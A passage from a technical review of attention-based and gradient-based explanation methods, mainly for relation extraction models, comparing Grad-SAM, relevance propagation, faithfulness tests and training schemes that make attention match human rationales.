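| Attention from the classification token | 0.812 / 0.165 | 0.911 / 0.177 | 0.941 / 0.055 | 0.639 / 0.082 |
| Attention, all heads and layers | 0.801 / 0.113 | 0.855 / 0.118 | 0.837 / 0.047 | 0.632 / 0.093 |
| Positive gradients without attention | 0.819 / 0.179 | 0.911 / 0.132 | 0.946 / 0.059 | 0.657 / 0.120 |
| Attention times gradient, negatives kept | 0.810 / 0.152 | 0.778 / 0.120 | 0.743 / 0.052 | 0.636 / 0.103 |
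| Grad-SAM | 0.823 / 0.195 | 0.921 / 0.140 | 0.949 / 0.065 | 0.662 / 0.122 |

Grad-SAM did best in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was on news items, where masking the tokens with the most attention from the classification token lowered accuracy more. The third row is the most informative because it uses only the positive gradients. Adding attention improved those results by at most 0.016, and usually by less than 0.01, so nearly all of Grad-SAM's advantage comes from the gradients. Dropping the negative gradients helped much more, raising F1 on film reviews from 0.743 to 0.949.

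For tasks with more than two classes, Barkan and colleagues took the gradient of the correct class, which may differ from the class the network predicted. On news items, Grad-SAM therefore used the correct class to choose the tokens, while attention did not. A developer explaining a new prediction wouldn't know the correct class.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Grad-SAM credits each token with the attention that its position receives, even if the vector there has collected most of its information from other words. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method tries to trace the information back to the input. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 for the class to be explained and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to what each contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those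 units get 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this step carries the relevance back through the network. With $x_j$ as the value of unit $j$ and $w_{ji}$ as its connection to unit $i$, the rule for positive contributions is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{k} (x_{k} w_{ki})^+} \, R_i ,$$

where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero.

The rule keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer. Attention breaks it because an attention layer multiplies weights by vectors, and the network computes both from the input. Residual connections cause another problem, in which the two branches can receive enormous relevances of opposite sign. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the relevances to restore the total and limit their size. They then multiplied the relevance $R$ of each attention weight by its gradient $\nabla A$, dropped the negative products and averaged over the heads:

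$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h \big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+ , \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two tables, $b$ numbers the layers and $I$ represents the residual connection. The classification token's row of $C$ contains the scores. The procedure is the same as attention rollout, except that it uses relevance times gradient in place of the raw weights.

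A year later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevances with the attention weights themselves. This version starts with $R = I$ and updates it at each layer:

$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h \big(\nabla A \odot A\big)^+ , \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R .$$

A score that combines attention with saliency is much easier to apply than methods that need special rules for the other parts of the network, because it uses only the attention weights and their gradients.

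In the earlier two-layer example, adding gradients to rollout makes the score for "born" depend on the relation. In the first layer, "Warsaw" attends to "born" with a weight of 0.8. In the second, the classification token attends to "Warsaw" with a weight of 0.8 and to "born" with a weight of 0.1. Suppose the second-layer gradients are 2 for "Warsaw" and 1 for "born", which gives products of 1.6 and 0.1. The first-layer gradient for the weight on "born" is 1 when the relation is "born in" and −1 when it is "lived in", and all other gradients are zero. For "born in", the word "born" scores 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.38. For "lived in", the path through "Warsaw" has a negative product, so the method drops it and "born" scores only 0.1. "Warsaw" scores 1.6 in both cases. Rollout alone would give "born" a score of 0.21 for both relations.

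Chefer and colleagues compared the scores mainly on images. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured the area under a vision transformer's accuracy curve.

| Score | Most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance times attention, no gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 |
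| Relevance times gradient (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention times gradient (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Both combined scores did better than rollout, and the 2021 version did about as well as the 2020 one, so Chefer and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation is unnecessary. The gains over rollout are modest, and results for pixels may not hold for words. For text alone, they tested plausibility by comparing the 2020 method with human rationales for film reviews, where it did better than attention, rollout and the other baselines. The 2021 experiments included removal tests on text, but in networks that answer questions about images and can often rely on the image instead.

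Later work on relevance propagation includes AttnLRP, which adds rules for the step in which queries and keys produce the weights. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared two relevance propagation methods with plain gradients on errors made by language models. Changing the tokens ranked highest by relevance propagation corrected all the errors, while changing those ranked highest by gradients corrected 96.7%. Correcting an error took an average of 2.0 token changes with CP-LRP, one of the relevance methods, and 3.7 with gradients. These results are better evidence than a clear heatmap, but the study did not test relation extractors.

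*Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts the constant total of relevance as an advantage of relevance propagation over attention, but a method can preserve the total and still divide it wrongly among the words. Chefer and colleagues' final scores don't preserve the total, because their method multiplies the relevances by gradients and drops the negative products.

### Attention and saliency in relation extractors

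Relation extraction researchers have mostly treated attention and saliency as alternatives. Shahbazi and colleagues tested the two separately, as did Tang and Surdeanu. Chen and colleagues used integrated gradients alone, as did *Normal vs. Adversarial*, which rejected attention because Bastings and Filippova consider saliency more faithful.

Two biomedical systems also use attention without multiplying it by saliency or averaging the two. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach* describes a classifier for biomedical relations and displays its last-layer attention for correct and incorrect predictions. *GeMI* handles a neighbouring task, extracting attributes such as a donor's sex from descriptions of genomic experiments. It can infer that a donor is male from a mention of prostate cancer, so its developers wanted users to see which words an answer came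 from. They tried LIME, attention and gradients separately to highlight these words, and found LIME impractical for real-time use.

A medical system outside extraction does multiply them. *Adaptive Vision–Language Transformer for Multimodal CNS Tumor Diagnosis* describes a network that reads scans and clinical text. It scores each word as

$$S_i = a_i \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial z_i} \right\rVert ,$$

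where $a_i$ is the word's attention weight, $z_i$ its vector and $\hat{y}$ the predicted probability. In the bag model, this formula would count attention twice, because the gradient with respect to a sentence's vector already contains the factor $a_n$. With the weights held fixed, the score would be $a_n^2 \lVert r \rVert$. Rescaled to sum to 1, the Curie weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The ranking is the same and the weak sentence has nearly disappeared, so the heatmap looks more decisive without containing any new information.

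Averaging has a different problem. Attention weights sum to 1 while gradients can be any size, so the average depends on how the developer rescales the gradients. If the attention saliencies of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.27 are rescaled to sum to 1 and averaged with the weights, the three sentences get about 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30. The sentence about the visit then looks almost as supportive as the second birth sentence, even though it counts against the relation. Showing the two scores side by side would at least let a user see that they disagree.

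### Whether the scores have the right sign

Liu and colleagues designed a test for this kind of error, which they call a faithfulness violation. They find the item $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, replace or remove it, and measure the change in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\Delta C = p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*) .$$

If the item's score $w(x^*)$ is positive, the probability should fall, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. If the score is negative, the probability should rise. A violation occurs when $w(x^*) \cdot \Delta C < 0$.

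Attention passes the test in the Curie bag, because removing the sentence with the largest weight lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.80. The unsigned saliency of attention fails because it ranks the sentence about the visit first with a positive score, but removing that sentence raises the probability to 0.88.

Liu and colleagues tested nine scores on nine datasets covering six tasks, none of them relation extraction. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, setting the attention on it to zero, and replacing it with a mask. The table gives the share of violations and the comprehensiveness for most of the scores.

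| Score | Violations, simpler networks | Comprehensiveness, simpler networks | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.060 | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.248 | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.310 | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.370 | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention times gradient, one layer | 0.069 | 0.359 | 0.287 | 0.127 |
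| Rollout | not tested | not tested | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Relevance times gradient (Chefer, 2020) | not tested | not tested | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers (Chefer, 2021) | not tested | not tested | 0.212 | 0.318 |

Every score produced some violations. In the simpler networks, such as LSTMs with one attention layer, attention times gradient produced few on some datasets, with violations in 2% of Yelp reviews and 3% of news items, compared with 31% and 28% for attention alone. In transformers, even the best score had the wrong sign about one time in five. Attention was hardly better than random scores, and gradient times input was slightly worse than random. Liu and colleagues found that violations generally became more common as they added layers to the simpler networks, which fits the view that gradients become less reliable in deep networks.

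The transformer results all come from two networks that answer questions about images, so the exact rates may not hold for a BERT-based relation extractor. The simpler networks are more like older extractors that use attention over words.

Liu and colleagues attribute attention's failures to its lack of negative weights, but their own results only partly support this. When they multiplied attention by the absolute value of its gradient, which gives a score that can't be negative either, violations still fell from 31% to 15% on Yelp and from 28% to 7% on news items. Keeping only the gradient's sign reduced them to 16% and 18%. Chefer and colleagues' scores drop all negative products, yet they had the fewest violations in transformers. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a better item to rank first. A score with few violations may be unable to identify evidence against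 a relation, because some of these scores have no way to represent it.

The test also checks only one item per text. In the Curie bag, the products 2.5, 2.0 and 0.2 would pass because the first birth sentence supports the relation, even though the product for the visit sentence has the wrong sign.

### Whether combining makes explanations more faithful

The case for combining attention with saliency is strongest in networks with several layers where attention alone does badly. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, multiplying attention by its gradient across all layers raised comprehensiveness from 0.136 to 0.318 and halved the violations. Doing this in only the last layer gave fewer violations than attention alone but slightly lower comprehensiveness, so tracing the scores through the network seems to matter as much as the multiplication.

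The case for combining attention with gradients is weaker in simpler networks. Integrated gradients, which don't use attention weights as a separate factor, had slightly higher comprehensiveness than attention times gradient and only a few more violations. This result and the small contribution of attention to Grad-SAM suggest that a combined score is usually a much better explanation than attention alone, but only a little better than a good gradient score.

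Some of the steps also make heatmaps tidier without making them more accurate. Dropping negative values removes evidence against the relation, and multiplying by attention twice exaggerates the largest weights. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* treats it as an advantage of relevance propagation that its scores are concentrated on fewer tokens. But a network may draw on many words, as Serrano and Smith found when they had to remove most of the text to change some predictions, and a sharp heatmap would then be misleading.

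Comparing a combined score with gradients can't establish whether the score shows what a model uses, because the score already includes the gradient. Comparing attention weights with gradients is also circular, though less so. With the weights held fixed, gradient times input in the bag model is $a_n s_n$, which contains the attention weight as a factor. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, so part of the high agreement they found with the averaging encoder follows from how they computed the gradients. Agreement with annotators is also weaker evidence if the network was trained to control the same gradient score, as in some of Shahbazi and colleagues' experiments.

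Removal tests avoid this problem by measuring the output directly. *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) ranks the sentences of a document with several methods, including plain input gradients and integrated gradients. It then gives the extractor the top sentence, the top two and so on, until the extractor repeats its full-document prediction with at least a set fraction of the original probability. The check doesn't use gradients, so a gradient score can fail it. But it measures only sufficiency and stops once it has enough evidence, so it can miss other sentences that would have been enough on their own. Gradients and leave-one-out can also miss repeated evidence, and they can agree simply because both do.

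None of these scores reveals the shortcut through entity names if it is computed for whole sentences. In the version of the Curie bag where every sentence scores 2 because of the names, attention times gradient still ranks the birth sentences first. The gradients of the attention scores are all zero, which shows that the weights don't matter but not why. To find the shortcut, a developer has to compute scores for the words inside each sentence, or replace the names and run the extractor again.

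## Extractors designed or trained to explain themselves

An explanation computed after training can only describe the network as it is. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that its attention weights or gradients make better explanations. They have trained these scores to match the evidence people marked, changed what the attention weights multiply, or limited what the classifier receives. Training on human evidence makes agreement with people a much less useful test, because a good match then mainly shows that the training worked.

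### Training attention on marked words

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) adapts Zhang and colleagues' position-aware network to opinion relations, where the task is to identify the sentiment between two entities. In "I respect my collaborator", the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator" and the rationale is "respect". The paper uses two datasets with human rationales. MPQA covers positive, neutral and negative opinions, and GFBF covers whether one thing is good or bad for another.

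They converted each rationale into a set of ideal attention weights $A$, which divides the weight equally among the marked words and gives the other words none. If there is no relation, every word gets the same weight. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, \alpha) ,$$

where the first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises attention weights $\alpha$ that differ from the ideal ones. For a one-word rationale, the second term is $-\ln \alpha_i$, where $i$ is the marked word. It is about 3.0 if that word has a weight of 0.05, and 0.69 if it has a weight of 0.5.

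For pairs known to have a relation, this training raised the network's accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF. Just 100 rationales were enough for a gain of about 2.5 points.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the network's confidence most. They counted how many words a user would have to check, in order of attention, to reach that word. For correct predictions on GFBF, this training reduced the average from 8.5 words to 2.0. Before it, the words ranked above the influential one had 78% of the attention weight, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking, so the original weights were misleading, not just noisy. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", for example, the original network attended to the target, while the retrained one attended to "hurt".

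On MPQA, the retrained weights looked better to crowd workers but failed the same test. The workers compared the two networks on sentences that both had classified correctly. They judged the retrained weights a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time and the original weights 87.9%. They preferred the retrained weights in 34.7% of comparisons and the original ones in 18.0%, with ties in the rest. But a user going by the retrained weights would have to check an average of 17 words to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it had 69% of the weight, which is worse than random.

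Zhong and colleagues suspect that the MPQA rationales, which average more than four words, are too long. Those in GFBF average fewer than two. If annotators mark "dissatisfaction over", the ideal weights give half the attention to "over", which the network may not need. Long rationales also make the test less reliable, because words that can replace each other look unimportant when masked one at a time. Still, the MPQA result is a clear reason not to judge trained attention by its appearance.

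### Training attention on evidence sentences

Annotators of documents usually mark whole sentences as evidence, not individual words. *DREEAM* (Ma, Wang and Okazaki, 2023) uses the evidence sentences in DocRED to train ATLOP, the document-level extractor that computes a weight on every token for each entity pair. It adds up the token weights within each sentence and trains the model to make these totals match the human evidence.

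In an article about an episode of the sitcom *Blackadder*, for example, the first two sentences are the evidence that Prince Edmund is a character in the series. The ideal totals are 0.5 for each of these sentences and 0 for the others, including two later sentences that also mention Edmund. If an entity pair has several relations, DREEAM pools their evidence. If one relation needs sentences 1 and 2 and another needs only sentence 1, the ideal totals are 2/3 for sentence 1 and 1/3 for sentence 2, and the extractor gives the same evidence for both relations. Ma and colleagues call this a major limitation.

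With BERT as the encoder, this training raised the F1 score for finding evidence sentences from 42.8 to 52.1, but raised the F1 score for relations only from 61.0 to 61.4. The explanations therefore improved much more than relation extraction did.

The benefit was larger when Ma and colleagues used DREEAM to produce more training data. They ran the trained network on about 102,000 automatically labelled documents and trained a second network to reproduce its token weights. They then fine-tuned the second network on the human-labelled documents. Its F1 score for relations was 65.3, compared with 63.8 for a network trained on the same documents without any evidence. Its evidence score was 55.7, compared with 47.1. For most of its training, however, the second network was learning to reproduce the first network's attention weights, so any flaws in those weights could carry over.

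DREEAM also takes little memory to train, because it uses weights that ATLOP computes anyway. It needed 11.8 GiB, while EIDER, an earlier extractor with a separate component for finding evidence, needed 43.1 GiB.

But good sentence weights don't prove that the extractor used the sentences. ATLOP's classifier receives a vector for each entity as well as the context vector computed with the weights. If the entity vectors reveal the relation, the network can attend to the right sentences and make little use of them. This is a realistic concern because ATLOP and similar extractors did well with only the entity names in tests by Chen and colleagues.

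DREEAM's human evidence doesn't specify which words within a sentence should get the attention weight. Putting all of a sentence's weight on its full stop would match DREEAM's target totals for each sentence as well as putting it on the trigger word. Chen and colleagues found that full stops were among the most important tokens in ATLOP's predictions, according to integrated gradients. They also found that tokens at certain positions in a document mattered much more than others, although the human evidence was spread almost evenly.

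An optional last step in DREEAM makes the output depend more directly on the evidence. It runs the extractor on a short document made from the selected sentences and combines the resulting scores with those from the full document. This raised F1 for relations from 61.4 to 62.6. Using only the scores from the short document would tie the output more closely to the evidence, because other sentences could then affect the output only by influencing which sentences the extractor selects.

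### Training attention to follow phrases

Attention can also be trained to follow a tidier pattern without human evidence. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model, with a penalty, strongest in the last layers, on attention between different phrases. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 7.57 to 7.87. Diederich also reports a "fidelity" score, but it measures how closely the attention weights follow phrase boundaries, not whether they explain the output.

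One example sentence begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity". The last token put 58.4% of its attention on "The neural network" and 5.1% on "detected suspicious activity". Diederich interprets this to mean that the model based its decision mainly on the subject. But the subject includes the first token of the text, a common attention sink, so the large weight may have little to do with the phrase's meaning.

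### Training gradients on marked words

If attention weights can match human evidence without affecting the output much, training the gradients might seem safer, because they describe how the output responds to the input. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, added a penalty for each marked word whose gradient is negative:

$$\lambda \sum_i \max\Big(0, \; -Z_i \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i[j]}\Big) .$$

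Here $f$ is the network's output for the positive class, $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $Z_i$ is 1 for marked words and 0 for others. If the entries of a marked word's gradient are 0.3 and −0.5, they sum to −0.2 and the penalty is 0.2. If they sum to 0.01, there is no penalty, even if an unmarked word has a much larger gradient.

A positive sum also doesn't guarantee that the word supports the output. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the word's vector is (−1, −1). The gradient's components sum to 2, so there is no penalty, but gradient times input is −2, so by that measure the word counts against the output.

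Ghaeini and colleagues tested this training on two tasks related to relation extraction. In event extraction, the network decides whether a sentence describes an event, and the marked words are the event's triggers. In the other task, the network decides whether a sentence from a children's book contains the word missing from a question, and the marked word is that missing word. The table shows how often the marked words had a positive gradient, and how much removing them reduced the share of positive examples that the network found.

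| Dataset | Positive gradients, ordinary training | Positive gradients, saliency training | Fall after removal, ordinary training | Fall after removal, saliency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE) | 61.6% | 99.3% | 32.6% | 40.9% |
| Events (ERE) | 51.6% | 99.8% | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Missing names | 52.3% | 98.2% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Missing nouns | 47.8% | 99.1% | 57.4% | 60.4% |

The first two columns measure what the training rewarded, so the near-perfect scores are not surprising. The removal test is better evidence. Its results improved on every dataset, but by much less. On the missing names, the share of positive gradients nearly doubled, but removing the marked words had almost the same effect as before. F1 rose by between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

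### Training a network to ignore distractors

Shahbazi and colleagues applied a similar idea to bags of sentences, without human rationales. During training, they added a distractor sentence to each bag, which should be irrelevant to the bag's relation. They took this sentence from another bag that had the same entity types but not that relation, and replaced its entities with those of the original bag. For the relation "born in" between Marie Curie and Warsaw, "Albert Einstein lectured in Berlin" could become "Marie Curie lectured in Warsaw". If they couldn't find such a sentence, they used a random one from a bag with no relation.

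They measured each sentence's contribution by gradient times input, $GI$, and added this loss:

$$\max\big(0, \; \gamma + GI_{d} - \max_n GI_n \big) + |GI_{d}| ,$$

where $d$ is the distractor, $n$ runs over the original sentences and $\gamma$ is a very small margin. The first term penalises the network if the distractor contributes more than the best original sentence. The second pushes the distractor's contribution towards zero.

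Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that distractors improve extraction and bring saliency, gradient times input and attention closer to the annotators' judgments. The table gives results before and after adding distractors. Accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve up to a recall of 0.4, and the other columns give Kendall's tau for confident correct predictions.

| Network | Accuracy | Attention | Gradient times input | Saliency | Leave-one-out |
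|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention, names | 25.1 → 27.1 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Selective attention, types | 26.1 → 27.7 | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.21 → 0.22 |
| DirectSup, types | 26.9 → 27.8 | 0.28 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

The claim about attention holds only for DirectSup, which had much more room to improve. In the selective attention network, agreement fell slightly with both names and types, though the drops are small enough to be noise.

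Gradient times input agreed better with the annotators after training in all three networks, but the loss also controlled that score. Leave-one-out is more independent of the training because it doesn't use gradients, and its agreement with the annotators hardly changed. The training therefore seems to have improved the gradients more than it changed which sentences the output depended on.

In the bag model, the distractor loss can be zero while attention remains poor. Suppose a bag has one original sentence with a score of 3 and a distractor with a score of 1. If both have an attention score of 1, softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, and the logit is 2. By gradient times input, the original sentence contributes 0.5 × [3 + (3 − 2) × 1] = 2, and the distractor contributes 0.5 × [1 + (1 − 2) × 1] = 0. The distractor loss is therefore zero, and minimizing it requires no change to the model. But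 the distractor still has half of the attention weight, and removing the distractor would raise the logit from 2 to 3.

### Scaling attention by word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, addressed a different problem, the mixing of words in hidden states. They multiplied each word's contribution by a second number that ignores context:

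$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_{x_i} h_i .$$

In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each vocabulary word. It computes $s_{x_i}$ by multiplying that number by the sum of the entries in the word's input vector. A word such as "terrible" therefore has the same $s$ in every review, while its attention weight $\alpha_i$ and hidden state $h_i$ depend on the rest of the text.

Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words from texts in five classification datasets, none of them for relation extraction. The table compares ordinary networks with networks that use the simplest scaling. Its results are for additive attention, which scores words with a small network, and are averages over five encoders and the five datasets.

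| Ranking | Predictions changed by removing the top word, ordinary | With scaling | Share of words removed before the prediction changes, ordinary | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Attention times gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

Scaling made attention weights slightly worse at identifying the single most important word and slightly better at ranking words for removal. Only the combined score clearly improved. The formula gives reason to expect this, because $h_i$ is now multiplied by $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, and a picture of $\alpha_i$ leaves out $s_{x_i}$. If the logit is linear in $c$, with weights $w$, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $s_{x_i}(h_i \cdot w)$, which includes the missing factor.

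Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that attention times gradient in a scaled network did better in 40 of 50 cases than word removal, gradient times input and integrated gradients in ordinary networks. Scaling also improved those other scores in most cases, so part of the advantage probably comes from the scaled network's predictions being easier to change, not from better word rankings.

The method reduced classification performance only slightly, but it may suit relation extraction less well. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and died in France", the word "born" matters for Warsaw and not for France, yet it has the same scaling number for both pairs. The network would still need attention and context to tell the two pairs apart. Unless developers hide the entity names, the network could also learn large numbers for those names and strengthen the shortcut.

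### Letting the classifier use only selected words

Tang and Surdeanu built the restriction into the extractor, whose explanations matched human rationales much better than the other methods they compared. It works in four steps:

1. SpanBERT encodes the whole sentence, with the entity names replaced by their types.
2. One classifier uses the hidden state of the classification token to decide whether there is any relation.
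3. An explanation classifier labels each word as important or unimportant.
4. A relation classifier averages the hidden states of the important words, does the same for the subject and the object, and uses the three averages to choose a relation.

All three classifiers first train on sentences that match a hand-written rule, with the words in the rule treated as important. The rules cover only 20.7% of the TACRED training sentences that have a relation, and 24.2% of those in CoNLL04. For other sentences, the extractor has to find the important words itself. Words that the explanation classifier scores above 0.8 count as important, and those below 0.2 as unimportant. If it gives "born" a score of 0.86 and "in" a score of 0.25 in a sentence with "was born in", only "in" is uncertain. Training then tries "born" alone and "born in", and keeps whichever makes the relation classifier more confident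 in the correct relation.

The restriction did not reduce extraction performance. The table gives the F1 scores for relations. The unsupervised version selects its words without the rules.

| Extractor | TACRED | CoNLL04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SpanBERT | 70.1 | 75.8 |
| Unsupervised rationale | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Tang and Surdeanu's extractor | 70.5 | 79.5 |

The difference on TACRED is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain on CoNLL04 is larger, but it can't be credited to better explanations, because the unsupervised version did almost as well with words that hardly matched the human rationales. Training took about six times as long per batch as it did for ordinary SpanBERT, but prediction took the same time.

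### Testing "faithful by design"

Tang and Surdeanu did not test faithfulness because they considered their extractor "faithful by design", since the relation classifier relies only on the selected words. The relation classifier does use only the hidden states of those words, but SpanBERT encodes the whole sentence before the explanation classifier selects any of them. The hidden states can therefore contain information from words that the explanation leaves out.

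In one example, the extractor correctly identifies a subsidiary relation in a sentence about the Industrial Policy Department of China's National Development and Reform Commission. It marks only "of" and "the" as important. These words connect the two names, but they also occur in many sentences about other relations. The explanation doesn't show that the hidden states at "of" and "the" may contain information about the department and the commission, or that the relation classifier also receives the hidden states of the two entities.

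The explanation also doesn't cover the decision about whether there is a relation, which depends on the classification token and so potentially on every word. This decision matters a lot in TACRED, where most examples have no relation.

A simple test is to hold the selected words and the entity types fixed, change another word, and run the encoder again. If the relation classifier used only the selected words and the entities, its output would not change. To guarantee this, a developer could use a second encoder that receives only those words. This might reduce performance somewhat, since Tang and Surdeanu found that a shared encoder did better than two separate encoders in the unsupervised method.

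Even with a second encoder, the explanation classifier would still use the whole sentence to select the words, so the selection itself could carry information. For example, the explanation classifier could learn to select "the" for one relation and "of" for another, and the relation classifier could learn this code. Training on rules makes such a code less likely, but many sentences match no rule. For these, the procedure keeps whichever uncertain words help the relation classifier most.

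Tang and Surdeanu also converted the explanations into rules. From "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", their program produces a rule that matches "daughter" and its grammatical links to two people. The resulting system extracted relations considerably better than the hand-written rules but not as well as the neural extractor. Like hand-written rules, the new rules fully explain the outputs of the system that uses them, but they only approximate what the neural extractor does.

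### Slots for whole facts

*SMARTe* (Tan and Kok, 2025) presents an extractor that finds the entities as well as the relation. BERT encodes the sentence, and the network then uses attention to gather information from the tokens into a fixed number of vectors called slots. It updates each slot several times with a weighted sum of token vectors. Each slot produces one fact or none, so a user can view a separate attention heatmap for each fact.

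Ordinary slot attention makes the slots compete for each token. This is a problem when one entity takes part in several facts, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, office and marriage. SMARTe therefore uses optimal transport, which distributes attention across all tokens and slots together and divides the tokens less rigidly. This raised F1 from 91.9 to 92.7 on New York Times sentences and from 84.5 to 85.8 on WebNLG, a dataset with many more relations.

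The best competing extractors scored 92.9 and 90.0 on the same data when they had to find the full name of each entity. SMARTe trails by more than 1% on WebNLG in this setting, although Tan and Kok describe it as within 1% of the best methods. They attribute the gap to relations with fewer than ten training examples. When systems had to find only the main word of each name, SMARTe scored 92.6 and 93.4, and the best competitor scored 93.7 and 94.7.

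Tan and Kok say every prediction SMARTe makes can be traced to a slot and the tokens that contributed to it. They criticise other extractors because a user can't tell whether the vector for "Barack" has absorbed information from "president". But SMARTe's slots attend to BERT's hidden states, which have the same problem. SMARTe also predicts only the relation from the slot alone. To find where each entity starts and ends, it combines the slot with the hidden states of all the tokens, so the heatmap covers only part of the computation behind a fact.

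Tan and Kok support the explanations only with heatmaps they inspected themselves. They ran no removal test and did not compare the heatmaps with human rationales. Some of the heatmaps are useful. One sentence says that Mary Schapiro had become head of NASD, a financial regulator, succeeding Robert Glauber. The dataset links Glauber to NASD, but SMARTe linked Schapiro to it, and the heatmap highlighted the words connecting her to the organisation. A developer could see from this that the output was reasonable and that the dataset had missed a fact.

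Tan and Kok also report weaker cases. For rare relations, such as a person's ethnicity, SMARTe sometimes gave the right answer with an incoherent heatmap. For the relation between a place and a larger one that contains it, most of the attention was on the object's name. They think the network recognises such facts from its training instead of inferring them from the sentence. If so, the heatmap may accurately show what the network used, but it would not help a reader who wants evidence in the text.

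## Attention as a guide to reasoning in large language models

A generative language model extracts a relation by writing it out. If a user asks how Marie Curie and Warsaw are related, the model might produce a few sentences of reasoning and then "born in", one token at a time. Each new token has its own attention weights over the prompt and everything the model has already written.

This greatly increases the number of weights. BERT computes 129,600 for a sentence of 30 tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model with 1,920 heads, whose answers to mathematics problems averaged about 4,200 tokens. An answer of that length involves roughly 17 billion weights. An explanation also has to specify which of the model's words it explains, because the weights behind "born in" differ from those behind the sentence before it. "Born in" may also depend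 on the source text only indirectly, through a reason the model wrote earlier. That reason looks like an explanation too, and most users would rather read it than a heatmap of the weights.

### Shifting attention and removing heads

Researchers can test whether attention controls what a model writes by changing the attention weights and observing the output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* did this with four small open models of 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. It tested the idea that function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model carry context across a clause. The experiment added a constant to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers, before the softmax.

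With a constant of 2, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The 16–24% increase in attention that the study reports is relative to these small starting weights, not a share of all attention.

The models' use of context hardly improved. GPT-2 and the 1B LLaMA showed no significant gain. OPT gained 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, for a net effect of about zero. The 3B LLaMA got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. The study concludes that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive. This fits the distinction Kobayashi and colleagues drew between an attention weight and the vector it multiplies.

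The result is weaker evidence against attention than it may seem. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a word's weight by about 7.4 relative to words without the bonus, yet the measured weights rose by at most a quarter. The study checked them only at a distance of five tokens. It also pushed every head towards every comma, which is very different from one trained head putting weight on "born". The experiment shows that raising attention to a whole class of words doesn't help these models, but a particular head's weight on a trigger word could still matter.

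The study also argues that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but its figures partly suggest the opposite. Average attention was lower at 80 tokens than at five by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the 1B LLaMA and 82% in OPT. At 80 tokens, the models ranked the right name above three others in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively, so the model whose attention fell least did best. Three models that differ in many other ways can't establish a connection, but this comparison is not evidence against one. Within OPT, retrieval did improve with distance while attention fell, but the spacing between the competing facts also changed.

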